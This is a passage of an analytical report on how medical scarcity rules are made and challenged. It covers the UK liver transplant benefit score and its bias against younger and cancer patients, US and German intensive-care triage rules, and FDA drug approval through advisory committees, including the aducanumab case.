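Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, quote the developers as saying that they stopped at five years because longer follow-up was not readily available. NHS Blood and Transplant did hold some longer records, and its 2015 report gave survival from registration for a period that began in January 2003. But data on survival without a transplant are sparse well before five years, because most patients have received a liver, died or left the list within two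 years.

### Approval in 2015

The score originated in NHSBT's Liver Advisory Group. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*, the group advises NHSBT, which appoints its chair from among transplant professionals. Zalewska (2015), in *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation*, records that the advisory group wrote that year's allocation policy and that a Transplant Policy Review Committee gave final approval on behalf of NHSBT's board. Although the group lacked the formal power to approve the policy, it was in substance the body that chose to use a benefit score.

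The score took about as long to develop as the American kidney rule. The group set up a working party in 2007, held a consensus conference in 2012 and received a firm recommendation in 2014. After scrutiny by patient groups and others, it approved the score in principle in May 2015. A smaller core group then worked out the remaining details. Its members included NHSBT statisticians, liver doctors from several transplant hospitals and Martine Walmsley of PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*).

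The main evidence was a simulation using the 1,287 patient registrations and 629 donors from 2013. It compared the existing system with three alternatives, which ranked patients by need (shortest survival without a transplant), utility (longest survival with one) or benefit (largest gain in survival from one).

| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Expected patient-years |
|---|---|---|
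| Existing system | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by benefit performed best in the simulations, and NHSBT told hospitals to expect 45 fewer deaths a year. But ranking by need alone prevented just as many deaths. The second model, which adds predicted survival after transplant to the benefit score, gained 75 patient-years, or about three weeks per patient. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the score counts survival only within a five-year window, and almost everyone is predicted to live about 4.5 of those years after a transplant, so this prediction hardly affects the ranking. They say the simulations gave clear signals of this before launch, and the table supports them.

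Walmsley (2015), in *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*, sent the advisory group PSC Support's response on 11 March, two months before the approval. She agreed that benefit was the best principle, but objected that counting only five years understated what younger patients would gain. She also warned that the modelling predicted that fewer young people, fewer cancer patients and fewer people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) would get a liver in their first year on the list. She asked NHSBT to study the effect on younger patients and to schedule at least three reviews, with patients involved, in the first five years.

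So the group could have foreseen both problems, which a patient charity had described in writing. NHSBT agreed to set up a monitoring committee that included a lay member and a patient group, but the cap remained. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the developers did not realize how severe its effect would be. This is plausible, since the two totals used to pick the winner contain no information about age.

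### Cancer patients near the bottom

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), published in *The Lancet*, drew attention to the first problem to surface, which affected patients with liver cancer. Adding liver cancer to a patient's record, with everything else unchanged, increased the patient's predicted survival without a transplant. Cancer patients therefore seemed to need a liver less, and were rarely selected by the score for the first three years.

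NHSBT's monitoring committee had already noticed how few offers these patients were getting, and in November 2019 the advisory group set up a working unit of six doctors and two NHSBT statisticians to update the score. A default setting caused part of the problem. The score uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, and both included the year a patient joined the list. Anyone who joined after 2012 had no year in the data, so the score treated them as having joined in the earliest year, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for patients with it.

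These defaults made new patients without cancer look closer to death than they were, relative to new patients with cancer. In the methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the estimated risk of death among patients without cancer was highest in 2006, at nearly five times the 2009 level. Among patients with cancer, the estimated risk in 2009 was fairly low, at about 40 per cent of the 2011 level.

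The companion results paper, also called NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, measures how much this mattered. Cancer patients made up 21 per cent of the simulated waiting list. Under the original settings, they ranked first for 26 of about 556 livers. The number rose to 104 when the statisticians changed only the default year for cancer, from 2009 to 2011. The public could not have guessed from a list of the score's 28 inputs that the choice of default year would decide who got some 80 livers.

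In November 2021 the unit recommended a version that put a cancer patient first for 82 livers, and NHSBT brought it into use on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after launch. Oddly, among patients without cancer, the new version assigned hospital inpatients only 55 per cent of the risk of death of comparable outpatients. That figure was in the methods paper, but NHSBT did not neutralize the inpatient factor until May 2023. Earlier, in September 2019, an untested change was accidentally introduced into the liver scheme alongside new kidney and pancreas rules and affected the rankings for eight days.

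The results paper also tested subgroups by age. Patients aged 17 to 49 made up 31 per cent of registrations and had received 28 per cent of the livers. Under the recommended version they would receive 24 per cent. Patients aged 60 or over made up 33 per cent of registrations, and their share of the livers would rise from 38 to 45 per cent. The unit attributed the shift to the greater age of cancer patients and recommended the change anyway. That may have been a reasonable trade-off, but the unit had chosen to judge the simulations by deaths, patient-years and the share of cancer patients, so nobody had set a limit on how far the age balance could move.

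### The effect of age

The most detailed measurement of the age effect comes from Edinburgh. Researchers calculated scores using synthetic data and the records of 1,808 patients whom the Scottish transplant unit had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease by the standard blood-test measures, but the median score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger.

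Nearly all of that gap comes from the first model. It predicted that older patients would live 263 days without a transplant and younger ones 861, a difference of 598 days. With a transplant, the predictions were 1,599 and 1,573 days, a difference of 26. An older patient could reach a score likely to bring an offer while still too well to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients had to become critically ill to reach such a score. The American and continental European systems in the comparison favoured neither age group.

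The cap is therefore only half of the explanation, and the other half is the prediction that a young person will survive much longer without a transplant than an older person with the same blood results. Narayanan and colleagues accept that prediction as broadly correct, and if it is, putting the older patient first is a defensible response to urgency. The prediction is hard to verify because doctors gave livers to the sickest patients in the years that supplied the data, so the records lack many deaths that would otherwise have occurred on the waiting list. NHSBT's statisticians gave extra weight to the remaining patients to compensate, and acknowledged that this left wide margins of error.

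The *Financial Times* brought the problem to public attention in November 2023, in an investigation that Narayanan and colleagues recount. The investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who found out by accident that a score would determine her place in the queue. Her liver doctors knew little about the score, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She worked out the effect of age herself with an online calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had built with his team.

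Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, overstated a real disadvantage for younger patients when he told the newspaper that those under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. In NHSBT's simulation of the 2022 version, 78 of 556 livers went to patients aged 17 to 39. But younger patients do wait longer. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that they waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

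### What NHSBT says in its defence

NHSBT responds that somebody has to make hard choices and that the score saves lives. Allen and colleagues report that in the score's first two years of use, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplantation did not worsen.

The later record is less impressive. In the years before the score, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the score may still be doing better than the old system would have done. But national sharing began on the same day as the score and would have helped very sick patients in regions with few livers, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate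 their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing explains some of the gain.

NHSBT's tables provide a better argument than the overall total. In the scheme's first full financial year, 28 of 394 patients aged 60 or over (about 7 per cent) died waiting or became too ill, compared with 12 of 376 aged 17 to 49 (about 3 per cent). The rate was more than twice as high among older patients even though the score favoured them. Anyone who proposes moving livers to younger people has to take those deaths into account.

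A score built only from survival leaves out most of what young patients lose. In testimonials for PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), patients describe years of exhaustion, constant itching and lost careers, and one had planned suicide. Narayanan and colleagues object that health systems have drifted into maximizing totals because totals are easy to compute, without a democratic decision. They do not reject such calculations, and they credit the developers with care and good intentions.

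### Challenging a rank

A patient who thought the score was wrong could not appeal against their rank, and doctors could not override the score, although a national panel does hear appeals about admission to the list. Centres still had discretion over livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of September 2025 calls this discretion a lifeline for some of its members.

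Collective pressure eventually had an effect. In April 2025 PSC Support and six other patient organizations asked a formal NHSBT review to reconsider the cap and the weight given to age, include quality of life, and submit the calculation to peer review. The request for peer review points to a weakness in the original approval. The same organization had designed, simulated, approved and monitored the score, and the critics who exposed its stranger results had to publish them in journals.

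In its draft recommendations, which PSC Support quotes in its September statement, the review conceded much of the case against the present score. It proposed a score centred on need, in which age would not count as an unadjusted variable and patients whom the formula serves badly would get extra points. It also proposed giving patients access to a calculator and introducing appeals immediately. The change in how age enters the prediction of need would help a 30-year-old. Ranking by need would not help by itself, because the present score already ranks mainly by predicted need.

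PSC Support was also troubled to learn from the review that NHSBT had gone more than five years without making some agreed adjustments. PSC Support wanted centres to keep their discretion over the other livers until a new score had been shown to work. In the December 2025 and January 2026 *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. NHSBT was still examining the impact of the recommendations, more than ten years after Walmsley's objection. Rowe had sat on the working unit that recommended the 2022 update and had co-written the *Lancet* letter about its predecessor.

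## Intensive-care triage rules in the United States and Germany

Hospitals use a crisis triage protocol to decide who gets a ventilator or intensive-care bed when there are too few for their patients and they can neither borrow equipment nor send patients elsewhere. The protocol may go unused for ten years and then be needed to make these decisions within hours, so it lacks the records of daily use that eventually reveal faults in a transplant score. Whoever approves it has to rely on forecasts, and there may be no time to correct it once people are dying.

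### How a protocol ranks patients

Many American protocols start from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which doctors devised in the 1990s to describe how ill intensive-care patients were. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), so the worst possible total is 24. The kidney points depend mainly on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood.

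The protocol then converts this total into priority points. *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (White and Lo, 2020) sets out the approach behind a University of Pittsburgh model policy that several states adapted. In the policy's early form, a patient received points from both right-hand columns below, and the patient with the fewest points had the highest priority.

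| Priority points | Organ-failure score | Other illness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 6 | |
| 2 | 6 to 8 | A major condition that substantially shortens life |
| 3 | 9 to 11 | |
| 4 | 12 or more | A condition likely to cause death within a year |

Suppose patient A has an organ-failure score of 7 and no other illness, which gives 2 points. Patient B has a score of 5 and serious heart disease, which gives 1 + 2 = 3 points. A gets the ventilator because the lower total has priority, even though B's organs are working better. If the protocol ignored other illnesses, B would have 1 point and go first.

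Ties are common because there are so few possible total scores. The Pittsburgh policy broke them in favour of younger age groups, allowed some priority for workers vital to the emergency response, and used a lottery for any ties that remained. It had no outright exclusions, whereas New York's 2015 guidelines excluded patients with certain conditions, such as very severe burns, from receiving a ventilator before anyone calculated a score.

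A triage officer, usually a senior doctor who is not treating any of the patients, applies the rule. The bedside doctor supplies the data and can continue to act in the patient's interest. Under the New York guidelines, the officer reassesses each patient on a ventilator after 48 and 120 hours, and a patient who is not improving may lose the ventilator to someone else.

### Who approved the American plans

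In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, urged states to prepare such plans. In general, state health departments wrote the plans with committees of doctors, ethicists and lawyers, while senior health officials or governors decided when they would apply. In New York an expert task force drafted the guidelines and the health department published them as voluntary advice. The governor never ordered hospitals to use them, even in the spring of 2020. In Idaho the director of the health department activated crisis standards across the state in September 2021, after consulting an advisory committee.

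US state plans for allocating ventilators differed a good deal. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State During the Coronavirus Disease 2019 Pandemic* (Piscitello et al., 2020) found public guidelines in 26 states in May 2020. Fifteen used the SOFA score to first rank adults, 11 excluded some adults outright, and six considered whether other illnesses limited a patient's life expectancy. The same patient could therefore be eligible for a ventilator in one state and excluded in another.

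Many hospitals had no triage policy of their own. *Ventilator Triage Policies During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Antommaria et al., 2020) reports that 36 of the 67 bioethics programme directors who responded to a survey said their associated hospital did not yet have one. Some states wrote their policies during the emergency. Massachusetts published a plan on 7 April 2020 and revised it within two weeks, after critics objected that its treatment of other illnesses would disadvantage disabled people and Black and Latino patients.

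### Complaints to the federal civil-rights office

Alabama's 2010 plan described people with severe intellectual disability, advanced dementia or severe brain injury as possibly poor candidates for a ventilator. In March 2020 two disability organizations, the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc, complained to the Office for Civil Rights in the US Department of Health and Human Services. The office enforces the federal laws that forbid discrimination based on disability, age and race in health programmes that receive federal money.

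Four days after the complaint, the office issued a bulletin warning that hospitals must not refuse care because of stereotypes or judgements about a disabled person's quality of life. It closed the Alabama case on 8 April. The state said that newer guidelines had replaced the 2010 criteria in February, and agreed to take the old document off its websites and not to bring similar rules back. Hospitals had been able to use the criteria for ten years before a complaint during an emergency led to their removal.

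Settlements followed with Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Utah, regional bodies in Texas, and Arizona, and they went further than deleting named disabilities. Several states agreed to stop considering long-term survival, which would move patient B ahead of patient A in the example above. Tennessee agreed that people who use a ventilator in daily life could keep their own machine in hospital. Some states also had to allow adjustments to SOFA. It rates brain function with a coma scale that tests speech, so a patient who has never been able to speak would be scored as sicker than she is.

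The office therefore changed rules that it had no power to approve in advance. It worked quickly because the complainants could read the plans and hospitals had not yet applied the disputed criteria. But it examined only what someone complained about, and each settlement bound only the body that signed it. In 2024 the department wrote part of this position into a regulation, which bars hospitals from refusing treatment because of bias about a disability or because they believe a disabled person's life is worth less.

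### The Maryland forums

*Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Daugherty Biddison et al., 2018) reports on 15 half-day forums, held around Maryland before the pandemic, in which 324 participants discussed how to allocate ventilators. Some forums were for the general public and others for health and disaster professionals. The participants were volunteers, not a random sample, so the results show what people concluded after several hours of discussion but are much weaker evidence of how many Marylanders would agree.

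Trained facilitators guided small groups through six principles: saving those most likely to survive the illness, saving those likely to live longest afterwards, favouring the young, favouring people whose work helps others, first come first served, and a lottery. Participants filled in surveys before and after. The two survival principles received the most support, but participants did not want survival to be the only consideration.

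Participants disagreed most sharply with expert guidance about patients already on a ventilator. Most bioethicists see no moral difference between withholding a ventilator and withdrawing it when another patient would benefit more, but many participants saw one. Of the 26 state guidelines that Piscitello and colleagues read, 22 discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

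*Too Many Patients* (Daugherty Biddison et al., 2019) describes the state framework that followed. It ranks patients mainly by organ failure, adds points for those likely to die within a year, and breaks ties by age group and then by lottery. Long-term survival therefore counts, but much more narrowly than if the framework compared total years of life. The framework would take effect only after an executive order. Its order of priorities fits what the forums favoured, but experts elsewhere had reached similar schemes without forums, so it is hard to tell how much the participants changed the framework.

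### Testing the scores

Forum participants discussed principles and could not have known whether the SOFA score predicts survival equally well for everyone. Three large studies from 2021 suggest that it does not.

| Study | Patients | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 95,549, over 111,885 intensive-care stays | At the same score, Black patients died less often than white patients |
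| Ashana and colleagues | 113,158, at 27 hospitals | SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 166,751 | SOFA and two other severity scores overestimated deaths among Black and Hispanic patients |

*Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, by Ashana and colleagues, also estimates that SOFA would have wrongly kept 9.4 per cent of all Black patients out of the top priority group. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the error.

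The kidney points show how this can happen. Suppose two patients each have 5 points for failing lungs and circulation, and one of them also has long-standing kidney disease with a steady creatinine of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre. Her kidney disease adds 3 points, bringing her total to 8. In the Pittsburgh table, this moves her from 1 priority point to 2, which lowers her priority. The score treats her stable condition as though her kidneys had just failed. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, so this error affects them more often.

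The size of the bias is somewhat uncertain. Deaths in hospital partly reflect families' decisions to stop treatment, and Black families in the United States decide to stop it less often. Some of the difference may therefore come from later deaths that hospital records miss. The studies by Miller and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues also share a database, so they are not fully independent. Still, the results agree on the direction of the bias. All three studies used records from before 2020, so states could have run this subgroup test before they approved the score.

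SOFA was also a poor predictor of death from Covid-19, the disease that prompted states to turn to their protocols. *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score* (Raschke et al., 2021) examined 675 patients with Covid-19 pneumonia who needed a ventilator. A randomly chosen patient who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen survivor about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For age alone, the figure was 66 per cent. A state that wanted only accuracy would have ranked patients by age, the choice most likely to bring a discrimination complaint.

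### Germany's law of 2022

German intensive-care staff had triage guidelines from medical societies but no statute when the pandemic began. Nine people with disabilities or chronic illnesses went to the Federal Constitutional Court to demand firm rules, as Dawn reported. According to the Court's press release, *Der Gesetzgeber muss Vorkehrungen zum Schutz behinderter Menschen*, they argued that the legislature had violated the constitution's ban on disadvantaging disabled people by doing nothing to protect them.

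The Court agreed in an order of 16 December 2021. It accepted that doctors may choose patients by their chance of surviving the present illness, but it saw a risk that doctors would associate disability with poor prospects out of habit. It told the legislature to act without delay but left the means open, so parliament could have relied on procedure and training instead of written criteria. Dederer (2021), in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage*, argued on the day the order was published that a ban on discrimination would make sense only within a general triage statute.

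Parliament chose a statute, section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which took effect in December 2022. The Library of Congress' *Germany*, a legal report from December 2025, gives its main provisions:

- Doctors could consider only the patient's current and short-term probability of survival. Disability, age and frailty did not count.
- Once a patient had an intensive-care place, doctors could not take it away for someone else.
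- Two doctors with experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.
- The hospital had to document the decision and notify the authorities.

The law applied only where a communicable disease had at least partly caused the shortage. It contained no score and left doctors to estimate patients' chances of survival. An American protocol that uses SOFA and a table of points gives them much less discretion.

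The ban on taking a place away from a patient, which German lawyers call a ban on "ex-post triage", had the largest practical effect. Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators and gives them to the first ten patients, each with a 30 per cent chance of survival. The next day ten more arrive, each with an 80 per cent chance if ventilated and none otherwise. Three people can be expected to survive if the first ten keep the ventilators, and eight if doctors remove them and ventilate the second ten instead, which the ban forbids. A January 2024 post on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional lawyers, argued that the ban made the rest of the law practically irrelevant. That is nearly right in a full ward, because the survival criterion applies only when a place becomes free and several patients are waiting for it.

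### The doctors' complaint and the 2025 order

Fourteen doctors, supported by the hospital doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged the law on the grounds of freedom of conscience and the freedom to practise their profession. The local medical chamber, Ärztekammer Bremen, welcomed their success in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), which reports that two of them worked in emergency and intensive care in Bremerhaven.

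The Court rejected the claim about conscience because the doctors had described their work only in general terms, not a specific treatment decision. It accepted the claim about professional freedom. As the Library of Congress explains, that freedom includes a doctor's choice of treatment, and only a law that parliament had the power to make could restrict it. The constitution leaves to the 16 states every subject it does not assign to the federation. Federal law may cover measures against communicable diseases, but the Court held that section 5c dealt with the consequences of a pandemic rather than with fighting one.

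The order is dated 23 September 2025, and the Court published it on 4 November. Two of the eight judges dissented. The federal law gazette entry *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) declares the whole section void, and the effect is retroactive. The Court did not decide whether the survival criterion or the ban on ex-post triage was acceptable in itself.

Some doctors read more into the order than that. In *Besser spät als nie* (Hessisches Ärzteblatt, 2025), Edgar Pinkowski, president of the Hesse medical chamber, wrote that a statute can never regulate triage, because each decision needs a balanced judgement of the individual case that draws on medical expertise, ethics and humanity. The argument has some force, since no legislature can foresee every combination of illnesses and a doctor at the bedside knows things that a form leaves out. But the Court did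 not adopt it, and the 2021 order still obliges lawmakers to protect disabled patients.

### What the disability organizations answered

Disability organizations replied that the doctors were claiming authority over a question outside medicine. In the first response published by the Deutscher Behindertenrat, the national council of disability organizations, Martin Danner said that lawmakers must not make professional freedom absolute at disabled people's expense. The council argues in its fuller statement of April 2026, *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, that protection from discrimination is not a matter of medical skill, so parliaments may not delegate it to medical societies or individual doctors. Medical staff would still make the final decision, within legal limits.

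The council wants to keep the criterion of short-term survival and the ban on ex-post triage. It would forbid decisions based on frailty scales, remaining lifespan or quality of life, and would let another illness count only if it directly affects whether the patient survives intensive treatment. Hospitals would appoint trained representatives for disabled patients, record the facts and assumptions behind each choice, and involve nurses and doctors who are not treating the patients. Triage could begin only after a formal finding that the health system had collapsed.

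One of the council's proposals goes well beyond the 2022 law. It would forbid doctors to compare patients' chances of surviving intensive treatment when all of them have a real chance. A patient with a 20 per cent chance would rank equally with one who has an 80 per cent chance. This removes the step at which a biased estimate could do harm, but it also means losing lives that a reasonably accurate estimate would save. A hospital with only one bed would still need a way to choose, such as a lottery or the order of arrival, and the statement includes no method for this.

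The council also asks for at least as large a role as the medical societies in drafting the rules. There is a precedent in the second court case, where the Court decided to hear disabled people's own organizations as expert third parties. CBP, the Caritas association for disability services, welcomed that decision.

### Which legislature may decide

After the 2025 order, a contributor to Verfassungsblog complained that the Court had found "the legislature" in breach of its duty in 2021, then ruled four years later that the federal parliament was not the legislature responsible. The complaint is fair about the delay, because the first order did not settle which parliament had to act, and the federal parliament spent a year writing a law it had no power to pass.

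Two days after publication, the federal and state disability commissioners demanded uniform rules, warning that a person's survival must not depend on where they live (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen, *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). Uniform rules also matter in practice because German hospitals moved intensive-care patients across state borders during the pandemic. The sixteen state parliaments can create such rules by passing the same text, although any of them can also amend it.

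The states agree that Germany needs a triage statute but have made little progress towards one. In *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (Wahlen, 2025), a Green member of Berlin's parliament asked the city's government what it planned. It answered in December 2025 that the states had the power to legislate, and that all 16 needed the same rules. Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), the minutes of the state health ministers' meeting on 10 and 11 June, records a resolution that 14 states proposed and none opposed. The ministers agreed that a statute was needed and commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can pass one or federal law is necessary. They also asked for the opinion to list the minimum that a law must cover and propose wording.

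The federal parliament may still be able to protect patients from discrimination by regulating the contract between doctor and patient. The Court mentioned this option, according to the Library of Congress, but parliament had expressly declined to use it when it passed section 5c. The Court's reasoning concerned how the German constitution divides powers, so it gives other countries little help in deciding which level of government would make the better rule. In the United States, states choose the ranking and federal law limits which factors they may count. Germany's constitution sets a similar national limit, but no German state has written a ranking.

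### A rule or a doctor's judgement

Doctors in Germany have regained their discretion in triage, but they also face a legal risk. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out that section 5c no longer binds them and that this affects their exposure to criminal charges. A doctor who disconnects one patient to save another may have to defend that decision in a homicide case. In their resolution, the health ministers therefore ask for legal certainty for doctors as well as protection for disabled patients.

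Discretion is also harder to check. Researchers could find the racial error in SOFA because they could calculate the same score from the records of many thousands of patients. A doctor's unwritten estimate may contain the same error, or a worse one, but researchers have no record of it to test. The kind of documentation that section 5c required would help only if doctors recorded an actual probability and someone later compared it with the outcome.

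That makes a good case for fixing in law what doctors may not consider, who must take part and what they must record. (Germany's rule for unavoidable crashes of self-driving cars also works largely by forbidding certain considerations.) The case for putting a particular score into a statute is weaker, because a parliament would have been slow to remove creatinine in 2021. Whether a doctor may take a ventilator from one patient for another is a separate question. Better prediction can't answer it, the Maryland participants and the experts disagreed about it, and a doctor who guesses wrong may be prosecuted. Doctors need the legislature's authority most for this decision, and a legislature that leaves it to them is avoiding it.

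## Drug and medical software approval at the US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and many medical devices, including some software, in the United States. The amount of evidence it demands is a harm-allocation rule, even though the agency does not rank patients. When it demands more evidence, some patients die waiting for drugs that work, but when it demands less, others take drugs that are useless or harmful. Several proposals for an algorithm regulator use the agency as their model. Researchers have also collected data on how its outside experts vote, who pays them and how often officials follow their advice.

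### From application to decision

The sponsor, the company that wants to sell a drug, runs clinical trials and submits the results to the FDA. The agency's doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists then judge whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. For traditional approval, the sponsor must show that the drug improves how patients feel, function or survive. Accelerated approval, which is for serious diseases, requires only an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The sponsor must confirm that benefit in a later trial. According to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), neither federal law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely".

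The FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside experts, usually with a patient or consumer representative, to discuss a drug in public and vote. The agency decides whether to call a meeting and what to ask the committee, and the vote does not bind it. The director of the agency's drug centre can overrule the review team. Staff who object can start a formal dispute, which a board examines and the commissioner decides.

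Staff used that process over eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In 2016 the review team concluded that the drug raised levels of a muscle protein too little to predict any benefit, and the committee narrowly voted against it. Three of the six members who voted for it were patient and consumer representatives. The centre director approved it anyway, partly because the sponsor might otherwise run out of money for research, and the commissioner upheld the decision. This override in effect loosened the standard for a group of drugs. The FDA later approved three more on similar evidence, and HHS OIG reports that a reviewer of one of them saw no clear evidence that it met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

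### How often officials follow the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which advisory committees voted. The FDA departed from the committee's advice in 22 per cent of cases, and in three-quarters of those it was stricter than the committee.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, seem to find the opposite. They studied 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that disagreement usually meant approval after a negative vote. Their figures for new drugs explain the contrast:

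| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

After one year, the FDA had disagreed with the committees 30 times, taking the stricter position in 22 of those cases (73 per cent). Zhang and colleagues found almost the same share with a one-year limit. By 2022 most of the delayed drugs had reached the market, and so had a third of those the committees opposed. Many of these late approvals may have rested on new evidence, since the median wait after a negative vote was 700 days, but the FDA seldom asked the committees to review that evidence.

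Overall, 88 per cent of the agency's actions matched the advisory committee's vote. The experts may simply have predicted what officials would do, so this agreement does not prove that they changed anyone's mind. Officials can also influence the vote through the people they appoint. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that half of the voters at 88 meetings were temporary members. The FDA's action matched the majority vote of temporary members 87.5 per cent of the time and that of permanent members 80.7 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

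The agency has also been consulting committees less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. They cite an earlier study that found the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021. The high rate of agreement therefore applies only to the drugs that officials chose to send to a committee, a shrinking set.

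### Money and votes

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour that members without ties had. Members who served on advisory boards only for the sponsor had 4.97 times the odds. If 60 per cent of members without ties support a drug, these ratios imply support from about 69 per cent of those tied only to the sponsor and 88 per cent of those on advisory boards only for the sponsor. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no detectable bias.

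The advisory-board result is large, but a company may invite doctors onto its board because they already believe in its drug. Other studies are less clear. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* finds a weak link between ties and favourable votes under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a negative link under a broader one. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviews 18 studies and judges the evidence on committee members to be mixed.

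The evidence is stronger for members of the public who speak at the meetings. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of supporting the product. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* reports that 43 per cent of speakers at drug meetings from 2015 to 2023 disclosed a conflict. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) raise the same concern about committee members who represent the public in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reports that at some meetings more than half of these representatives had ties to industry-funded groups. Patients who join such groups may still give their honest opinion, but the FDA hears less from patients whom no one organizes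 or pays to travel to Washington.

The FDA checks advisory committee members' interests before each meeting and can exclude a member or grant a waiver. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examines 17 opioid meetings held between 2018 and 2025, each with about 29 invited members. It counts 15 exclusions, one financial waiver and seven permissions for members whose impartiality might be questioned. The FDA had still not finalized guidance on how it makes decisions about financial interests, more than 13 years after a law required it. Without that guidance, the process falls short of Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition.

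### The approval of aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted failure. The final data showed slower mental decline in one trial but not in the other, although both had the same design.

FDA staff and Biogen spent the next year studying the data together. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges, and says the agency lacked a clear record of the total. The agency and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, even though the agency's statisticians disagreed with the document's favourable reading of the data.

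The committee met on 6 November 2020. Ten of its 11 members voted that the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence of effectiveness, and one was uncertain. Five members voted that Biogen had strong evidence of an effect on plaque, and six were uncertain. In April 2021 an internal expert council also gave unfavourable feedback on traditional approval. Officials then switched to accelerated approval, with plaque as the substitute measure. They never asked the committee about this route, and granted the approval on 7 June after three weeks of review on that basis.

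Three committee members resigned, and one called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The FDA had not formally overridden the committee, because the committee had voted on a different question. But officials had overridden it in substance by finding a question the vote did not cover and deciding it without another meeting.

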